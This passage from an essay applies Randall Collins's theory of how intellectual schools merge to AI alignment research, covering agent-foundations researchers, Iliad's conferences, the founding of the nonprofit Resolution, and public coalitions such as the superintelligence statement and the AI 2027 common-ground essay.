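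These researchers did not merge even at their weakest, when Collins would expect them to combine. Someone helping them found an organisation said in the newsletter's comments that they had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. Another commenter thought they shouldn't try very hard to agree, because exploring separately was probably more useful. An umbrella group called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several of them but received only a little, so it looked as though they would keep applying separately.

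Researchers from different camps could meet at Iliad's conferences on the mathematics of alignment. Iliad planned the first, in August 2024, for more than 100 people, with separate sessions for the main topics. The speakers included Scott Garrabrant from the old MIRI team, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who had their own theories of concepts and agents, and Daniel Murfet, who studies how neural networks learn. In 2025, Iliad let participants choose the programme and added peer-reviewed proceedings. It planned the third conference, in August 2026, for 150 to 200 people.

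Attendance shows only that these researchers find each other worth hearing. The best evidence about their ideas comes from *Research Reflections*, in which Abram Demski writes that for ten years he had watched research partnerships drift apart. He blamed the lack of an agreed method, which left researchers to follow their own taste until they reached a deep disagreement. Then, at a small agent foundations conference in spring 2025, he gave much the same talk he had been giving for a year, but this time a conversation with Garrabrant about it changed what he worked on.

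Demski's next paper used Garrabrant's mathematics and some of Andrew Critch's ideas about the boundaries of agents. His former colleague Sam Eisenstat had meanwhile written "Condensation", a paper about concepts. It extended Wentworth's mathematics, although Eisenstat disagrees with some of Wentworth's philosophy. Demski and Eisenstat had both built their theories from random variables, which are quantities with uncertain values, but had defined them differently. Demski decided Eisenstat's definition was better and planned to rewrite his own work to use it.

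Demski gave up one of his own choices for a colleague's, so this is the beginning of a synthesis, though a small one. Demski says others may not share his sense of convergence, and that he had developed Garrabrant's ideas in a way Garrabrant didn't intend. One commenter agreed the theories had something important in common but could not yet say what. Much of the progress was in shared mathematics, which people with different philosophies can use, just as Buddhists of two schools could use most of Dharmakirti's logic.

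Training may matter more in the long run, since schools have merged only when they recruited successors together. By 2026 Iliad called itself an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. It was running month-long courses that covered the field broadly and a three-month research fellowship, and it selected applicants mainly for mathematical ability. If its graduates combine several of these theories instead of each joining one group, the theorists will have merged in Collins's sense.

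### One organisation for several theories

In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, joined with the small alignment group Timaeus to form a nonprofit called Sequent (Import AI, 2026). It later became Resolution. Its founders think AI companies' experiments will not give people good reason to trust a superintelligence before someone trains it. They want theories that explain when a safety method will keep working, and they plan to use AI to speed up the research.

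The founders expect their theories to complement one another. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn, which might show when to intervene in a network's training but not what behaviour to encourage. Debate and similar methods might show which behaviour to encourage. The founders say separate organisations that share ideas every six months would have time for very few exchanges before superintelligence arrived.

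However, they built the organisation to keep the theories distinct. A handful of research directors choose their own problems, hire their own staff and set the culture of their teams. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced one such team, made up of himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. The team intends to continue MIRI's research tradition and later hire junior researchers. Gillen says that joining does not mean endorsing everything else Resolution does, and he considers delaying superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research.

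Resolution is therefore an alliance within one organisation. It spans the split that began in 2016, because its leader, Geoffrey Irving, proposed debate while he was a member of the prosaic camp. Its founders hope to apply some ideas from agent foundations to existing language models, which would bring it closer to a synthesis.

The timing doesn't fit the rule that weak positions combine, because MIRI's former researchers stayed separate when money was short and came together only when it was plentiful. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the whole process took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant guarantees $108 million, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution also expects much more charitable money to reach AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock-market listing.

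A defender of Collins could answer that the theorists were still weak compared with the AI companies. Resolution's founders say they want to make the race between rigour and danger fairer, and they expected one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones. Harvard's field biologists were in a similar position when they organised. Their own funds were secure, but a much stronger rival was taking the new posts. On this reading, researchers combine when they are falling behind a rival but can still pay for a joint organisation. Collins's rule would need rewording to fit this, because he treats the decay of a school's own base as the main cause.

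Some theorists have stayed outside. Kosoy's research group has separate funding until about the end of 2027, according to ALTER (2026), the Israeli organisation that employs her. A group led by cryptographers has founded another theoretical institute, RESI, which aims to define safety precisely and then design systems that guarantee it. The field's growth is producing new groups as well as bringing old ones together. The groups may still share an attention space, since the board of the new Alignment Journal includes Kosoy, Murfet and the philosopher Seth Lazar, with Irving and Paul Christiano as advisers.

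### Coalitions in public

Public statements can attract many more people because signing one takes a minute and changes nobody's research.

| Text | Who joined | Opponent | What they agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 signatories | AI companies | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 50,000 signatories | Technology companies | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it |
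| Common-ground essay, November 2025 | The authors of two rival forecasts | Each other, in earlier essays | A list of shared expectations and policies |

The first two statements came from the same organiser. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley ignored the first, the pause letter. The second went further by asking for a prohibition with no end date, but its supporters were more varied. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also names the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and two former American national security officials, Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. Five Nobel laureates signed, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to support an open letter on AI safety.

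Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* names technology companies as the opponent and accuses them of pursuing a dangerous technology without proper safeguards or public consent. The statement itself makes its demand in one sentence, so people who fear extinction can sign it beside people who object on religious grounds or want voters to decide. The signatories are allied by a shared demand, like the three philosophers in the Athenian embassy to Rome. The statement has not yet won a prohibition, though the embassy did get Athens's fine reduced.

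The two conditions also postpone a disagreement among the signatories. Transformer reports that 30 percent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Signatories who share that view would split from the others once scientists agreed on a safe method.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, brought together people who had studied each other's arguments closely. Both sides had published long essays in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described AI automating its own research and transforming the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI's effects would spread gradually, like those of earlier inventions. The common-ground essay says that both found far more readers than their authors had expected.

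According to a machine-written abstract of the joint essay, listed under Kapoor (2025), the authors agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also support independent audits, openness from developers and limits on AI that improves itself without supervision.

Their doctrines did not move much closer. The *AI as Normal Technology* camp's guide to its own position had explained why a middle ground is hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. Kuhn gave a similar explanation of why scientific communities separate. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the other side, rejects six of the camp's theses, including the claim that society will adopt advanced AI slowly. The agreement is a policy alliance between camps that still oppose each other. It may even help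 both keep their places, since each essay gives readers a reason to look up the other.

In 2026, a coalition formed inside the industry when employees of AI companies signed a July letter about slowing automated AI research. They asked for much less than a ban, and they worked for the companies that the earlier statement had treated as the opponent. So they could agree with outsiders that a race was dangerous while disagreeing about whether anyone should work for the companies in it.
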